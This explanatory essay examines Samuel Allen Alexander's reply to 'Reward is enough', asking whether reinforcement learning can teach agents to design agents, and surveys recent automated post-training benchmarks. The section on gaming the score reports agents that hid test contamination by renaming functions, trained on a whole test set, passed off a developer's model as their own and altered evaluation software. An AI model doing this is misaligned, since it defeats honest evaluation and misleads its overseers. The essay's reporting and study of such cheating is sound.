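# Samuel Allen Alexander's reply to "Reward is enough": can reinforcement learning design reinforcement learners?

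## What does "Reward is enough" claim, and what does Alexander say it leaves out?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. Whatever the agent interacts with is called the environment. AlphaZero, a well-known RL system from the company DeepMind, learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and then learned chess and shogi the same way.

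In *Reward is enough*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, the DeepMind researchers Silver, Singh and two colleagues proposed that the pursuit of reward can account for intelligence in general, in animals as well as machines. They added that reinforcement learning (RL) may therefore lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The logician Samuel Allen Alexander noticed that they had not discussed the human ability to design RL agents. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, he asked whether reward could teach an agent to do that.

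### How an agent and an environment interact

Silver and colleagues describe RL only semi-formally, so Alexander supplies a definition of his own, a modification of one by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Fix a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions, each with at least two members. At every turn the environment sends the agent a *percept*, which is a pair: an observation and a number, the reward. The agent responds with an action. An agent π is then a function that takes any history ending in a percept and returns an action. An environment μ is a function that takes any history ending in an action (or the empty history, at the very start) and returns a percept. Put the two together and they generate a single infinite sequence:

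p₀ = μ(empty history), a₀ = π(p₀), p₁ = μ(p₀, a₀), a₁ = π(p₀, a₀, p₁), and so on.

The reward inside p₀ means nothing, since the agent has not yet done anything to earn it.

An agent can learn even though it is a fixed function, because the function's input is the whole history so far. The agent can respond one way to a short history and quite differently to a long one full of past mistakes, and learning in this setting is just that difference.

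Alexander's example is an environment that presents arithmetic questions. Each observation and each action is a single binary digit, so the environment spells out a question such as "What is 1 + 1?" as a string of digits, and the agent spells out its answer the same way. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete. The agent then gets −1 for a wrong answer or +1 for a right one, and a new question begins. At first the agent types gibberish. After millions of turns, it gives a correct answer by luck and gets its first +1. After billions more, it answers reliably, though it occasionally gives a wrong answer on purpose in case another response brings a higher reward. A good agent, in Alexander's sense, has no built-in knowledge of any particular environment, so it would learn chess if the environment used chess instead of arithmetic.

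This definition has many variants (random agents, infinite sets of actions, limits on what the agent can compute), and Alexander says nothing in his reply depends on which one is used.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

*Reward is enough* makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is the hypothesis that we can understand intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as "subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they exist because they help an agent get more reward from its environment. For example, a squirrel whose brain works to minimise hunger in a real forest has to recognise good nuts, move them, plan where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels about the locations. Memory and bluffing are by-products: the squirrel isn't rewarded for them directly, but it would go hungry without them. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded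 for cleanliness would need to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, predict future mess from conversation, and persuade small children to make less mess.

Silver and colleagues claim that almost any reward will produce intelligence as a by-product, provided the world is complicated enough. They also accept the weaker claim that one can in principle produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. In their most extreme example, an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might end up studying tides, inventing machinery and founding a company to collect more pebbles.

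The conjecture is that powerful RL agents in complex environments will *in practice* develop general intelligence by learning through trial and error. Richard Sutton, one of the four, distinguished the two claims in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021): in his view, reward is enough for the problem, "not for the solution". The hypothesis could therefore be true and the conjecture false, if no learning method that people can build ever finds the intelligent behaviour needed to maximise reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and that learning fails in some artificially constructed environments. Their evidence is a handful of successes in board games, Atari games and robotic grasping, problems they describe as far narrower than those natural intelligence faces.

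"Reward is enough" discusses seven abilities under separate headings: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation, and general intelligence. Alexander lists the first six and takes the argument to be an induction from them, that because reward suffices for these, it suffices for everything within human reach. That reading leaves out the seventh heading, where Silver and colleagues give a different sort of reason. They say that a rich enough stream of experience requires an agent to pursue a vast variety of subgoals to maximise one reward, and that whatever abilities the environment keeps requiring must eventually show up in a good agent's behaviour. This isn't a proof, but it gives their claim more support than six favourable cases. A counterexample would therefore have to be an ability that people have and that no environment would produce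 in a reward-maximising learner.

### The reply and its reception

Alexander earned a doctorate in mathematics from Ohio State University in 2013 and works on logic, epistemology and the philosophy of AI, according to his PhilPeople profile. At the time of the reply, he was at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission in New York. The paper was a contribution to CIFMA's *3rd International Workshop on Cognition*, a refereed workshop held online on 6 December 2021. Alexander also sat on the workshop's programme committee. Springer published the proceedings in 2022.

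In the workshop version, Alexander stated two theses. The first is that before concluding that RL is a direct path to AGI, we should establish that it is a direct path to the ability to design RL agents. The second is that this is not trivial. The Springer version states only the first as its main thesis and adds advice to sceptics. People once said that computers would never master chess, and then that they would never master Go. Alexander suggests that sceptics who want a safer position could say that computers will never master designing RL agents. He takes no stance on whether they would be right.

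Nobody appears to have published a reply to Alexander. The bibliographic site researchr lists no citations of his paper, *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, though such listings are often incomplete, and the paper's PhilArchive record shows more than 1,600 downloads. The subject itself still attracts interest. *Scalar reward is not enough*, another response to Silver and colleagues, has 58 citations in Scopus, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the hypothesis as the summary of a belief that RL is a necessary part of general problem-solving.

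Alexander's objection is also unusual in that he does not dispute the examples of the kitchen robot and the squirrel, but asks for one more ability. *Reward is not enough* (2022), by contrast, disputes the robot example. It argues that the robot must know what it is forbidden to do, which a reward for cleanliness does not teach it, and that it could learn what a spotless glass is by trial and error only with a human evaluator constantly at hand. Silver and colleagues had imagined occasional inspection.

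### The argument

Alexander calls the missing ability *RL-solving intelligence*, by which he means whatever aspect of human intelligence researchers use when they design RL agents. Designing an agent here means writing down its code, just as an agent might write a poem by writing down words. An agent that only changes its own behaviour as it learns has not designed an agent, just as a person who reads a book has not designed a new human being.

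1. People can design good RL agents.
2. An AGI has every intellectual ability within human reach.
3. So an AGI can design good RL agents. (From 1 and 2.)
4. So if RL leads to AGI, RL must lead to RL-solving intelligence.

The steps are valid, and they establish what else must be true if the conjecture is true. They give no reason to think the conjecture is false.

Alexander's argument depends mostly on its second premise. Silver and colleagues define general intelligence more loosely, as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. By that standard, a machine might qualify without being good at machine-learning research, as many generally intelligent people are not. They also stress that real agents have limited memory and must act in real time, since a lion may attack while an agent is still deciding whether to run. Designing agents might therefore take too much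 memory or time to count as something an AGI must be able to do. Alexander answers that AGI should include whatever people can do, whether they are panicking in front of a lion, enjoying a sabbatical, or working in a large, well-funded team with supercomputers. If the job takes *n* people, it may take *n* AGIs. This is a reasonable definition of AGI, and Silver and colleagues do speak of "perhaps ultimately all abilities associated with intelligence", but it is a demanding standard and Alexander's argument depends on it.

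A defender could reply that agent design would arise as a by-product, as bluffing does in squirrels. The pebble collector that invents new technology might also invent a learning agent to run the quarry. Alexander considers this in a footnote and asks how anyone could know that the agent *had* to design agents to get its reward. Learning systems are notorious for finding shortcuts. They exploit bugs in video games, and image classifiers have learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours. To be confident, he says, we need an environment that rewards the design of agents directly. That seems right if the aim is to be sure in advance. But it is an awkward demand to make of Silver and colleagues, who set aside rewards aimed at one particular ability as too easy a case. An agent that started designing other agents in order to collect pebbles would support their claim better than one rewarded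 directly for doing so, and we could find out whether this happens by watching the agent.

Alexander combines the question whether RL can "learn itself" (whether reward can bring an agent to design RL agents) with the question whether people can design good enough agents in the first place. He draws these consequences:

| | People can design good enough RL agents | People cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
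| **RL can learn itself** | Strong evidence for the conjecture | RL is not a practical path to AGI for people, whether or not it is a path at all |
| **RL cannot learn itself** | RL seems unable to lead to AGI, because reward fails for at least one human ability | RL is not a practical path to AGI for people, whether or not it is a path at all |

Even the best case is only "strong evidence", since some other ability might still turn out to be beyond the reach of reward.

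The word "good" is used in two senses. In the table it means good enough to become an AGI, and in 2021 nobody had shown that people could design agents that good. In the argument, Alexander assumes only that people have *decent* RL-solving intelligence, and his examples of such work are DQN and PPO, two standard learning algorithms. This weaker sense makes the first premise plainly true, but it also makes the table's bottom right cell too favorable to the conjecture. If people can design decent agents and RL can never learn to do even that, then RL lacks a human ability, whether or not people could ever have built the stronger agents.

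### The regress

Alexander also worries about what it would take to establish the conjecture. Suppose someone shows that an RL agent can learn chess. People designed that agent, so humans can design chess learners, and RL must now yield an agent that can do so too. Suppose someone shows that as well. Then people have designed a designer of chess learners, and RL must yield an agent that can do the same. Each success adds a new and harder ability to demonstrate, so Alexander concludes that trying to prove RL leads to AGI one ability at a time is an endless task.

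This shows only that the checking never finishes, not that any level is out of reach or even that the levels get harder after the first few. For example, nobody can check one value of *n* at a time that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to a perfect square, because there are infinitely many values, but a proof of a few lines covers them all.

Something similar could happen here if an agent could write another agent at least as capable as itself, including at writing such agents. The child could then do the same, and so could the grandchild, so every level would be reached at once. Alexander recognizes this possibility. He says a proof would have to short-circuit the process, perhaps through some self-referential argument, and then considers one environment that rewards a parent agent according to the quality of its children and another that rewards an agent for typing its own source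 code.

The regress is also a weaker objection to a conjecture about what will happen in practice than it would be to a claimed theorem. Silver and colleagues did not say that they could verify every ability. Every empirical generalisation covers cases that nobody has checked, and people reasonably accept some generalisations anyway. But the regress does rule out treating a growing list of mastered games as if it were nearly complete.

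### Are people already RL agents?

None of this would matter if the conjecture were trivially true, and there are two quick arguments that it is. One starts from the idea that humans are RL agents. If so, some RL agents clearly have human-level intelligence, including RL-solving intelligence.

Alexander distinguishes two senses in which a person might be an RL agent. In the *synthetic* sense, a person is an RL agent because she could enter a tournament of RL environments, sit in front of a screen, and choose actions in response to observations and rewards. He finds this fairly uncontroversial, given some idealisation, such as assuming that she lives forever. But it implies very little about AGI. Just as people's ability to play chess implies only that an AGI should be able to play chess, their ability to take part in RL environments implies only that an AGI should be able to take part in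 them, perhaps without doing well.

In the *organic* sense, reality itself is the environment, the senses supply the observations, and something like pleasure and pain supplies the reward. Sutton seems drawn to this picture; he told AIhub that "maybe we are just reward maximisers", though very complicated ones. Alexander thinks it would make the conjecture trivially true, and he raises three difficulties for it:

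- Silver and colleagues count the agent's body as part of the environment. The brain belongs to the body, so the agent would have to be something non-physical.
- The standard framework has one agent per environment, and there are billions of people in the world.
- It is unclear when the reward arrives. Does the punishment for touching a hot stove come at the fingertip, or on arrival in the brain, or after the brain has processed the signal?

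These objections are not equally strong. The one about bodies fails because Silver and colleagues place the boundary between agent and environment inside the body. In their squirrel example, the brain is the decision-making system, and it sends commands to the rest of the body. They have a standard answer to the problem of many people, which is to treat everyone else as part of each person's environment, and Alexander allows that something like this could be done. The stove example raises a real puzzle about how to apply the model.

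His broader point still holds. Physicists often speak as if the universe obeyed Newton's laws, and for many purposes that works, but we can't apply a theorem about Newtonian universes to ours without further argument. The human world may resemble an RL environment only as closely as our universe resembles a Newtonian one. One could go further than Alexander and deny that the organic sense would make the conjecture trivial. If people are RL agents, then a brain with a very long evolutionary history can reach human intelligence through reward, but that doesn't show whether the learning algorithms people write will do so in practice.

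### Was evolution reinforcement learning?

The other quick argument appeals to that evolutionary history. Evolution produced human intelligence, evolution rewards fitness, and so reward has already been enough once.

Alexander denies that evolution rewards anything. Random mutations arise, and organisms with harmful ones tend to leave fewer descendants. No organism ever receives a reward for its behaviour, except in a manner of speaking. He also does not think one could easily construct a suitable reward after the fact. A reward of +1 per child would not work, because an organism can have many children who are all unfit. For example, a mutation might increase both fertility and vulnerability to heat, so that the mutant's line flourishes for generations until a heat wave kills every one of them. Whether the mutant was fit depends on the fitness of its descendants, which depends on the fitness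 of theirs. Alexander also doubts that there is any canonical way to decide whether twenty weak children count for more than three strong ones.

Silver and colleagues, by contrast, write that one can think of natural selection, in the abstract, as a process that maximises fitness, which they measure by how successfully each individual reproduces. They call reproductive success "one possible reward signal" behind natural intelligence. They treat evolution and an RL agent's learning as different methods of maximising. Evolution uses mutation and crossover and may explain the baby's brain, while trial-and-error learning happens within a lifetime and may explain the adult's.

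Separating the hypothesis from the conjecture resolves much of this disagreement. The hypothesis requires only that one can *understand* abilities as serving some quantity. Reproductive success is a fair candidate, though biologists would have to settle how to measure it, including how to count grandchildren. The conjecture requires an agent that receives rewards and adjusts its behavior in response, and Alexander is right that natural selection supplies no such agent. A mutant killed by the heat wave learns nothing from it. Evolution is some evidence that a blind process of selection can produce minds able to design RL agents, but it doesn't show whether an RL agent can learn to design them.

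## Could an environment reward an agent for designing good agents?

It would be easy to reward an agent for designing other agents, but much harder to reward it for designing good ones. If every child agent earned the same reward, the parent would learn to produce trivial ones. Alexander therefore starts from an *agent measure* f, a function that takes the code of an RL agent and returns a number intended to measure how good the agent is. The environment then gives the parent a reward equal to its child's score.

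### How the design environment works

Alexander calls the environment M_f. It repeats one cycle forever:

1. Draw a pseudo-random number k.
2. Ask the parent to spend k keystrokes writing a child agent, together with a mathematical proof that the child really is an agent.
3. Compute f for the child. If the parent has not supplied both a child and a valid proof, the score is −1.
4. Pay the parent that score as its reward, and return to step 1.

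In Alexander's illustration, the parent types gibberish and collects many rewards of −1. Then, when k is 107, by luck it types a description of the agent that always takes action 0, with a one-line proof that constant functions don't get stuck in infinite loops. The reward for this almost worthless child is 0.000000000013, which is still better than −1, so the parent now has something to learn from.

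The number k is there to stop the parent from spamming. Suppose the parent could choose how much to type, and that a child worth 1 takes 10 keystrokes. Suppose also that no child is worth more than 2, and that any child worth more than 1 takes at least 100 keystrokes. Typing the simple child over and over earns 1/10 = 0.1 per keystroke, while the better children earn at most 2/100 = 0.02. The parent would never bother with the better ones. Once M_f fixes k, the reward arrives after the same number of keystrokes whatever the parent writes, so it can earn more only by writing a better child. (k also has to be large fairly often, since nobody could fit a serious learning algorithm into 33 keystrokes.)

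M_f requires a proof because an agent must, by definition, return an action for every possible history. Some code looks like an agent but runs forever on certain histories. If f works by running the child on benchmarks, such code could keep the scoring, and therefore M_f, from ever finishing. Rice's theorem, a basic result about what programs can decide about other programs, implies that no program can screen out all such code and keep all the genuine agents. A program can check a proof, however, so M_f requires the parent to supply one in a fixed system such as Peano arithmetic. The drawback is that the parent has to learn theorem proving as well as agent design. An engineer would probably impose a time limit instead and have the environment play a default action whenever the child took too long, so that any code would count as an agent.

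The need for a lucky first success is a bigger problem. On a keyboard with 30 keys, random typing produces a particular string of 107 characters about once in 10¹⁵⁸ attempts. Many different strings would be acceptable, but random typing is still very unlikely to find one unless the encoding makes valid answers unusually common. Silver and colleagues write that "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible", and M_f gives the same −1 for a near miss as for gibberish. Alexander suggests running agents such as DQN or PPO in M_f. Starting from scratch, they would probably fail, and we would learn more about sparse rewards than about agent design. A parent that could already program would have a better chance, but it would have acquired part of its RL-solving intelligence elsewhere.

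### What could f be?

The best-known candidate is the universal intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The measure is a weighted sum of an agent's performance over all computable environments μ whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one millionth.

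No program can compute this measure, mainly because no program can compute K. Proving that a program for μ is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever produce anything. Legg and Joel Veness later described a computable approximation, which samples environments at random and averages the agent's reward over runs of limited length. Alexander would like to see someone put a measure of this kind into M_f and run the best available agents there. If they designed agents better than themselves, he writes, that might be "the beginning of the singularity". He doubts this would happen but doesn't give his reasons in the paper. He has also proposed other measures, which a later section covers.

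Alexander complains that Silver and colleagues offer no such measure, which makes it hard to know what they mean by a "sufficiently powerful" agent. They do define a *good* agent as one that "performs well at maximising cumulative reward in its environment". But this definition ties goodness to a single environment and gives no way to rank agents in general, so readers must judge mostly by intuition which agents are "powerful". In M_f, a good agent by this definition is one that writes high-scoring children. Good agents therefore pass the test by definition, and the open question is whether anyone can build one.

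A high score on an aggregate measure doesn't imply success in M_f. Alexander compares this to a candidate who wins an election without winning a particular person's vote. Under the Legg–Hutter measure, a version of M_f whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so an agent could fail there completely with almost no effect on its total score. If f is the Legg–Hutter measure itself, M_f is not computable and is excluded from the sum. Alexander remarks that if good aggregate performance did imply success in M_f, the conjecture would in a sense be trivially true.

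### What would passing or failing show?

M_f rewards agent design directly, as Alexander wanted. It therefore tests only the weaker claim that a reward chosen for a behaviour can produce that behaviour, not the stronger hypothesis that abilities arise as by-products of other goals.

In principle, the weaker claim is almost certain to hold here. There are only finitely many strings of k keystrokes, so for each k some string earns the top score. If f is computable and k comes from a finite range, a parent could try every string of every permitted length, remember the best ones, and type those from then on. It would learn from reward alone to write the best children that M_f allows, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe. It remains uncertain whether a parent can learn agent design in a reasonable time, which is a question about the conjecture.

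If an agent passed in practice, that would therefore be good evidence for the conjecture, because the agent would have shown the one ability Alexander names as a possible gap. It would be much weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since somebody would have chosen the reward to produce that ability.

How much a failure would matter depends on its cause. If the parent never found a first valid answer, Silver and colleagues could reply that they had already conceded that learning fails in some artificial environments. It would be more damaging if the parent wrote valid children easily but stopped improving while still far worse than human designers. Neither result would refute the hypothesis, which is about the abilities that maximising reward requires, not whether a particular learner acquires them.

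### Is the test necessary?

Alexander uses his demanding definition of AGI to answer the objection that designing agents takes too much time and memory. Another objection is that RL need not design agents at all. It might help people invent a better programming language, processor or brain–computer interface, which they could then use to build AGI. Alexander accepts that this could happen but denies that RL would then have led to AGI *directly*. Nobody directly credits the inventor of the sail with discovering America. If indirect help counted, he says, one could also claim that "a word processor is enough", or that binary is.

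This is a fair reply to Silver and colleagues, who do speak of a "direct pathway". But an RL system could contribute far more than a word processor does without designing its successor unaided. If it did nine-tenths of the design work and people did the rest, comparing it to a sail would be odd. Much of the recent evidence concerns systems between these two extremes.

### What can machines design now?

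Singh and Silver, two of the four who wrote "Reward is enough", were already working on designing RL algorithms automatically before Alexander's reply. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), they, Oh, Hessel and other colleagues tried to discover from data the rule by which an agent updates its parameters, which researchers had previously worked out by hand. They also contributed to a much larger attempt, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025.

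Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network, the *meta-network*. It starts with random weights, so its initial learning rule is random. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns by this shared rule. The system uses their performance to compute a *meta-gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the meta-network so that agents using it would do better. After training on 57 Atari games, the rule also worked for new agents in unfamiliar environments. A second version, trained on a wider range of environments, performed even better. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks.

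This is strong evidence that machines can improve on human designs for at least one central part of an RL agent, but weaker evidence that *reward* can teach an agent to do so. In M_f, the parent receives one number for each submission and has to work out what to change, whereas a meta-gradient specifies how to change every weight in the network. The meta-network also takes no actions and writes no code, so it is not a parent agent in Alexander's sense.

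Large language models do write code, and *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can train other models. The task is post-training, which turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before post-training, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%.

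Scores have risen since. The best agent in the conference version of *PostTrainBench* scored 27.9%. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026), Gao, Yu and colleagues listed an official score of 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 on an updated version of the benchmark. They measured 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a slightly different set-up.

The early gains are less impressive than they look, since Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. On narrow targets, though, agents have already beaten professional teams. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, while Google's own version, built for general use, scored 67%.

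Very little of this involves designing RL agents. The agents in the original study overwhelmingly chose supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Only Claude models used RL, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Rank and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning is common on the internet, and so in the text these models learned from. An agent can also test its child during a run and try again, but its own weights stay the same, so the benchmark score doesn't train the designer.

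Gao and colleagues did train the designers. They built 281 post-training tasks, recorded stronger models working on them, and kept 324 sessions, discarding those that showed bad working habits or cheating and those in which the child model did not measurably improve. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on the remaining sessions. The larger model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 29.95%. On a shorter version of the benchmark, it scored 53.3 with both filters, 30.7 when they filtered only for good working habits, and 26.1 when they filtered only for improvement in the child model.

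The child's quality affected what the designer learned only by determining which examples the designer imitated. Silver and colleagues had warned that learning from a fixed set of data may solve only problems that the data already largely solve, and something like this happened here. Large gains on one writing benchmark often depend on having the child learn from a bigger model, but none of the retained sessions used that method, and the trained designer did not learn it.

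The shorter benchmark's score is close to a ready-made f. It measures how far a child has moved from the base model (0) towards the developer's post-trained version (1), and is capped at 1. Gao and colleagues used this score to evaluate designers, not as a reward for training them. They also did not have their trained models build an improved successor, which they leave to future work.

Designing agents also takes judgement about which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this judgement separately from programming. A model or a human expert acts as the Researcher and describes experiments in words, and a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. The eight tasks come from AI development, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each has a budget of 40 H100 hours. The human baseline is the best expert attempt at each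 task, from 24 experts in all.

Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, so cost is no longer much of an objection to having machines do research of this size. Having a separate programmer did not seem to matter much, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote all the code itself.

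Two further results bear on M_f. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and validation data, so the Researcher had to devise its own measure of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant, but it suggests that these designers rely heavily on someone else supplying a good f. Also, none of the 540 final submissions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so this doesn't show that the models are worse than people working under the same limits. But people have invented algorithms such as DQN and PPO, and no model has yet invented anything comparable in TasteVal.

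Jaffe and Sherburn also suggest that experimental judgement may have improved with general progress, without developers training for it directly. If reward were responsible, this would be the kind of implicit ability that "Reward is enough" predicts. But these models also learned from enormous amounts of human text, and the benchmark can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of reward.

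The table compares the four kinds of designer with Alexander's terms.

| Designer | Is it an RL agent? | Does it write the child's code? | Does the child's quality train it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The meta-network | No | No, it supplies a learning rule as network weights | Yes, through meta-gradients |
| Agents on PostTrainBench | Partly: language models whose training usually includes some RL | Yes | No |
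| RSI-Dojo models | Partly, for the same reason, but they learned this skill by imitation | Yes | Only through the choice of examples |
| Researchers in TasteVal | Partly, for the same reason | No, except when one model does both jobs | No |

None of them is an RL agent that learned to write agents by being rewarded for the scores of the agents it wrote. The experiment Alexander proposed is now much easier to imagine, since there are systems capable of writing agents and automatic ways to score them, but these results don't settle how it would turn out.

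### Would the parent game the score?

M_f rewards a high f, so it rewards designing good agents only if f measures their quality accurately. The PostTrainBench results suggest that a capable parent would exploit any difference between f and actual quality. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the runs for forbidden methods. In one batch, it flagged contamination (the use of test material in training) 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 trained on an entire science test, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. In earlier trials, an agent altered the evaluation software to raise its score.

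Rank and colleagues responded by giving such runs the score of the untrained base model. M_f would need a similar safeguard, because its proof requirement doesn't rule out a child that is a genuine agent but has memorised the benchmark. A sampling version of the Legg–Hutter measure could make memorisation less useful by drawing fresh environments for every evaluation. Careful design seems to help. In TasteVal, where the Researcher never sees the test data, an automated auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn credit this partly to prompts and tasks they designed to discourage cheating.

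## Can an agent be rewarded for writing its own source code?

M_f is only as good as the measure f, so one might try to do without f. Let k be the source code of some RL agent, and consider an environment that rewards an agent for typing k character by character. If the agent types a wrong character, the environment punishes it and makes it start again. A decent learner would eventually type all of k, and reward would then have taught one RL agent to write another.

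Alexander rejects this trick because copying a fixed string takes none of the ingenuity that goes into designing an agent, just as drilling one built-in strategy doesn't teach anyone chess. He admits that the trick shows we need to define carefully what it means to reward agent design. M_f has a milder version of the same problem, since brute force would earn the top score there too.

A more interesting environment would reward each agent for typing *its own* source code. Alexander thinks this would arguably count as agent design, and a particularly elegant form of it, like a person inventing AGI by introspecting until she could write down her own code. But he tentatively concludes that no such environment exists.

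### The disobedience argument

Suppose an agent with source code k is in an environment that, on every turn, displays a request to act differently from how the agent with code k would act in response to the current history. The agent is rewarded if it obeys and punished if it disobeys. It can't obey, because whatever it does is what the agent with code k does.

Suppose the agent knew that k was its own code and that it was a genuine agent, so that k always halts and returns an action. It could then safely run k on the current history and take a different action from the one k returned. That is impossible, so Alexander infers that the agent must lack at least one of these two pieces of knowledge. The environment can also report how many steps k needed on the previous turn, which would let the agent check that the earlier requests were accurate without risking an endless computation.

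Alexander calls the argument informal and uses "know" to mean "act as if it knows". An agent that runs k on the current history is itself k running on that history, so the simulated copy starts its own simulation, and so on forever. No agent can work like that, since an agent must eventually act. But the argument has a gap, because an agent might know both facts, see that the request is impossible, and press any key. The argument excludes this agent only if "acting as if it knows" means attempting the simulation whenever there is a reward for it.

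### What can a machine know about itself?

Alexander describes his argument as an RL version of a theorem about *knowing agents*. A knowing agent is an idealised reasoner, identified with the set of statements it knows, and it is mechanical if a program can list them. Assume that it knows basic logic and arithmetic, draws the consequences, and is truthful, meaning that whatever it knows is true. William Reinhardt showed in 1986 that such a machine can't know both its own truthfulness and its own code. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

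1. Let e be the program that lists what the machine knows. By a standard result of Gödel's, there is a sentence φ that arithmetic proves equivalent to "program e never lists φ".
2. Suppose φ is false. Then e lists φ, so the machine knows φ, so φ is true. This is a contradiction, so φ must be true.
3. Step 2 used only arithmetic, the machine's truthfulness, and the fact that e is its code. If the machine knows all of these, it can follow the same reasoning and come to know φ.
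4. Then e lists φ. But φ is true, and it is equivalent to the statement that e never lists φ.

If the machine lacks either piece of self-knowledge, it can't carry out step 2 itself, and the contradiction disappears. Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code, as long as it doesn't know which code. This is like knowing that a lottery has a winner without knowing who won.

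Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed the opposite case. For each number n, he wrote down a theory containing arithmetic, some basic rules of knowledge, and the claim that program n lists everything the machine knows. This claim is wrong for many values of n, but there is a mechanical way to turn n into a program that lists the consequences of theory n. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about self-reference in programs, guarantees that for some n, program n and this second program list the same statements, so the claim is correct for that n. The resulting machine knows its own code, and everything it knows is true, but it doesn't know that everything it knows is true. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), Carlson's result took much more work because his machines had to know their own truthfulness.

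Alexander (2020) points out in *Self-referential theories* that in both cases the machine's self-knowledge consists of infinitely many separate statements, not one general law. A machine that can't know all of these statements can still easily know some of them. For example, if it knows that 1 + 1 = 2, it can trivially conclude that if it knows that 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2. Aldini, Fano and Graziani (2015) describe a less trivial case in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?* Their machine knows its own code and knows that it is truthful about one particular statement, which concerns what happens when it runs that code on itself. This is compatible with Reinhardt's theorem, which only rules out knowing that one is truthful about every statement.

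The theorem gives Alexander's conclusion less support than it might seem to. His own 2013 machine knows its code, so knowing one's own code is possible in itself. Being truthful also differs from being an agent, because truthfulness covers everything the machine knows, whereas being an agent only requires one program to halt on every input. For many programs, that is easy to prove.

### Does typing your code require knowing it?

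The weakest step in Alexander's argument seems to be the move from what an agent can know to what an environment can reward it for typing. Programs that print their own source code are a familiar programming exercise. By Kleene's theorem, one can also write a simple agent that, in any environment, types its own code and a valid proof that the code always halts, then repeats this forever. Reward would not have taught the agent to do this, but the example shows that such typing is logically possible.

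Reward can also teach an agent to type its own source code, even if the agent doesn't recognize the code as its own. We can put an agent whose code happens to be k in the earlier environment, which rewards typing the fixed program k. If k is 10,000 characters long and the keyboard has 30 keys, an agent that tries the keys in order and remembers what worked will make about 14.5 mistakes per character, or 145,000 in all. That is slow but quite feasible, because the environment gives feedback on every character.

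The answer depends on whether the environment can be built for one agent or must work for every agent. For any agent that can learn a long string, there is an environment that rewards that agent for typing its own source code. Alexander seems to want a single environment that works for every agent, which is impossible in the ordinary framework, but for a simpler reason than the one he gives. An ordinary environment receives only the history of the interaction. If we add a line that does nothing to an agent's source code, the new version behaves identically to the old one, so both type the same string and get the same rewards. But their source code differs, so at most one of them can have typed its own.

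The disobedience argument still shows that an agent can't use its own source code to work out its next action and then take a different one. This limit barely weakens the conjecture that RL leads to AGI, because Alexander's test was whether RL can acquire abilities that people have. People can't write down their own source code or defy a correct prediction of their actions.

### Environments that can simulate the agent

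An environment would have a better chance of rewarding self-knowledge if it could examine the agent. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines environments that can. An *extended environment* is a function μ(π, history), which takes both the agent π and the history as input. It can run a copy of the agent on any history, including one that will never occur, and base the reward on what the copy does. Rewinding an ordinary environment and trying again would not achieve the same thing, because the real agent would remember the first attempt.

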